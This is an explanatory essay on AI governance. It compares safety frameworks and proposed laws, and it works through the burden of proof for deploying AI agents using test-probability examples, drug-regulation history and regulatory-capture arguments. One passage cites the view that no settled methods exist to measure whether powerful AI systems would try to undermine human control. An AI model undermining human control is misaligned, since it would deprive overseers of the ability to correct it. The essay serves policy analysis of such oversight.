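| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | Benefits justify the risk; a "strong argument" is recommended | Anthropic | Its leaders decide | New risk report every 3–6 months |
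| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | Safeguards sufficiently minimise severe harm | OpenAI | Its leaders decide, sometimes assuming danger | When capability rises substantially |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Voluntary | Risk reduced to a manageable level | DeepMind | Its managers decide | Regular early-warning tests |
| EU Code | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | State-of-the-art methods and risks within limits set in advance | Developer | Don't proceed unless the risk is acceptable | When the justification weakens, and usually every six months for top models |
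| SB 53 | Binding | None for the level of risk; developers follow their own framework | Developer discloses | Release allowed | For new or substantially modified models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No general level of proof | Company, with an outside auditor | Company decides | No general schedule |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Enough for government approval | Developer, with independent verification | No release without approval | Approval before a model's release |
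| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Government safety standards | Developer, with government testing | Government can block release | Before internal and external deployment |
| Amodei's plan | Proposed, partly adopted by Anthropic | Risk assessment and outside testing | Developer | Wait before using a new model to build the next | With new frontier models |

All of these rules allow a verdict that further evidence could overturn. The EU's safety margin and Anthropic's "strong argument" are meant to make the verdict somewhat resilient to new evidence, but neither sets a limit on how likely further research can be to change it.

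### Who should have to prove what?

Suppose officials may stop an AI agent only if they can show that it is more likely than not to be dangerous. An agent with a 10% chance of being dangerous could then be deployed without a test. It would have a 12.5% chance of failing one test, and a fail would raise the chance that it is dangerous to 64%, enough for officials to stop it. A developer that cares only about deploying would therefore gain nothing from the test and might be stopped from deploying the agent.

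If the developer instead has to show that the chance of danger is below 4.8%, it can't deploy without testing, and one test gives it an 87.5% chance of being allowed to deploy. The developer now wants to run the test, which is also better for everyone else.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that if governments demand too much evidence of harm before acting, they will systematically neglect risks that are hard to study or that companies have little reason to investigate. They point out that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose making the search for evidence one of the first aims of regulation, so that governments don't wait for evidence nobody is gathering.

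Others worry that a strict rule would keep safe systems from being used. If a regulator required an agent to pass ten tests in a row, 40% of safe agents would fail at least one. Even if the tests were free, the expected value of the procedure would fall from 7.6 with three tests to 5.4 with ten. The seven extra tests would catch very few additional dangerous agents, because three tests already catch more than 99% of them.

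In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 American law requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use. Both sides accepted that patients can suffer when a drug never reaches them.

Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition. If a safety case costs $10 million to prepare, a company with $50 billion in revenue can easily afford it, but a start-up might give up. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they are meant to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did when it limited most of SB 53's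 duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. But those duties would then not apply to a small company that built a dangerous model.

Large companies don't always ask for strict rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed letting the government block models that "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm", while avoiding heavy-handed powers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill the company circulated later would make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI and allied advocacy groups instead asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

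Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. If she is right, nobody can yet supply strong proof of safety, so requiring it for every advanced model would amount to a general ban. This is a serious objection to a universal requirement, but a weaker one to holding back a particular model when a failure could be catastrophic, because the lack of a good test doesn't make that model any safer.

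Governments can require every large developer to run certain tests for danger and publish the results, but still allow a limited release when the results are inconclusive. Requiring the tests removes the advantage of not looking. Governments could demand much stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Developers would still have an incentive to test badly, so someone other than the developer would need to choose some of the tests or check how often the tests detect models known to be dangerous.
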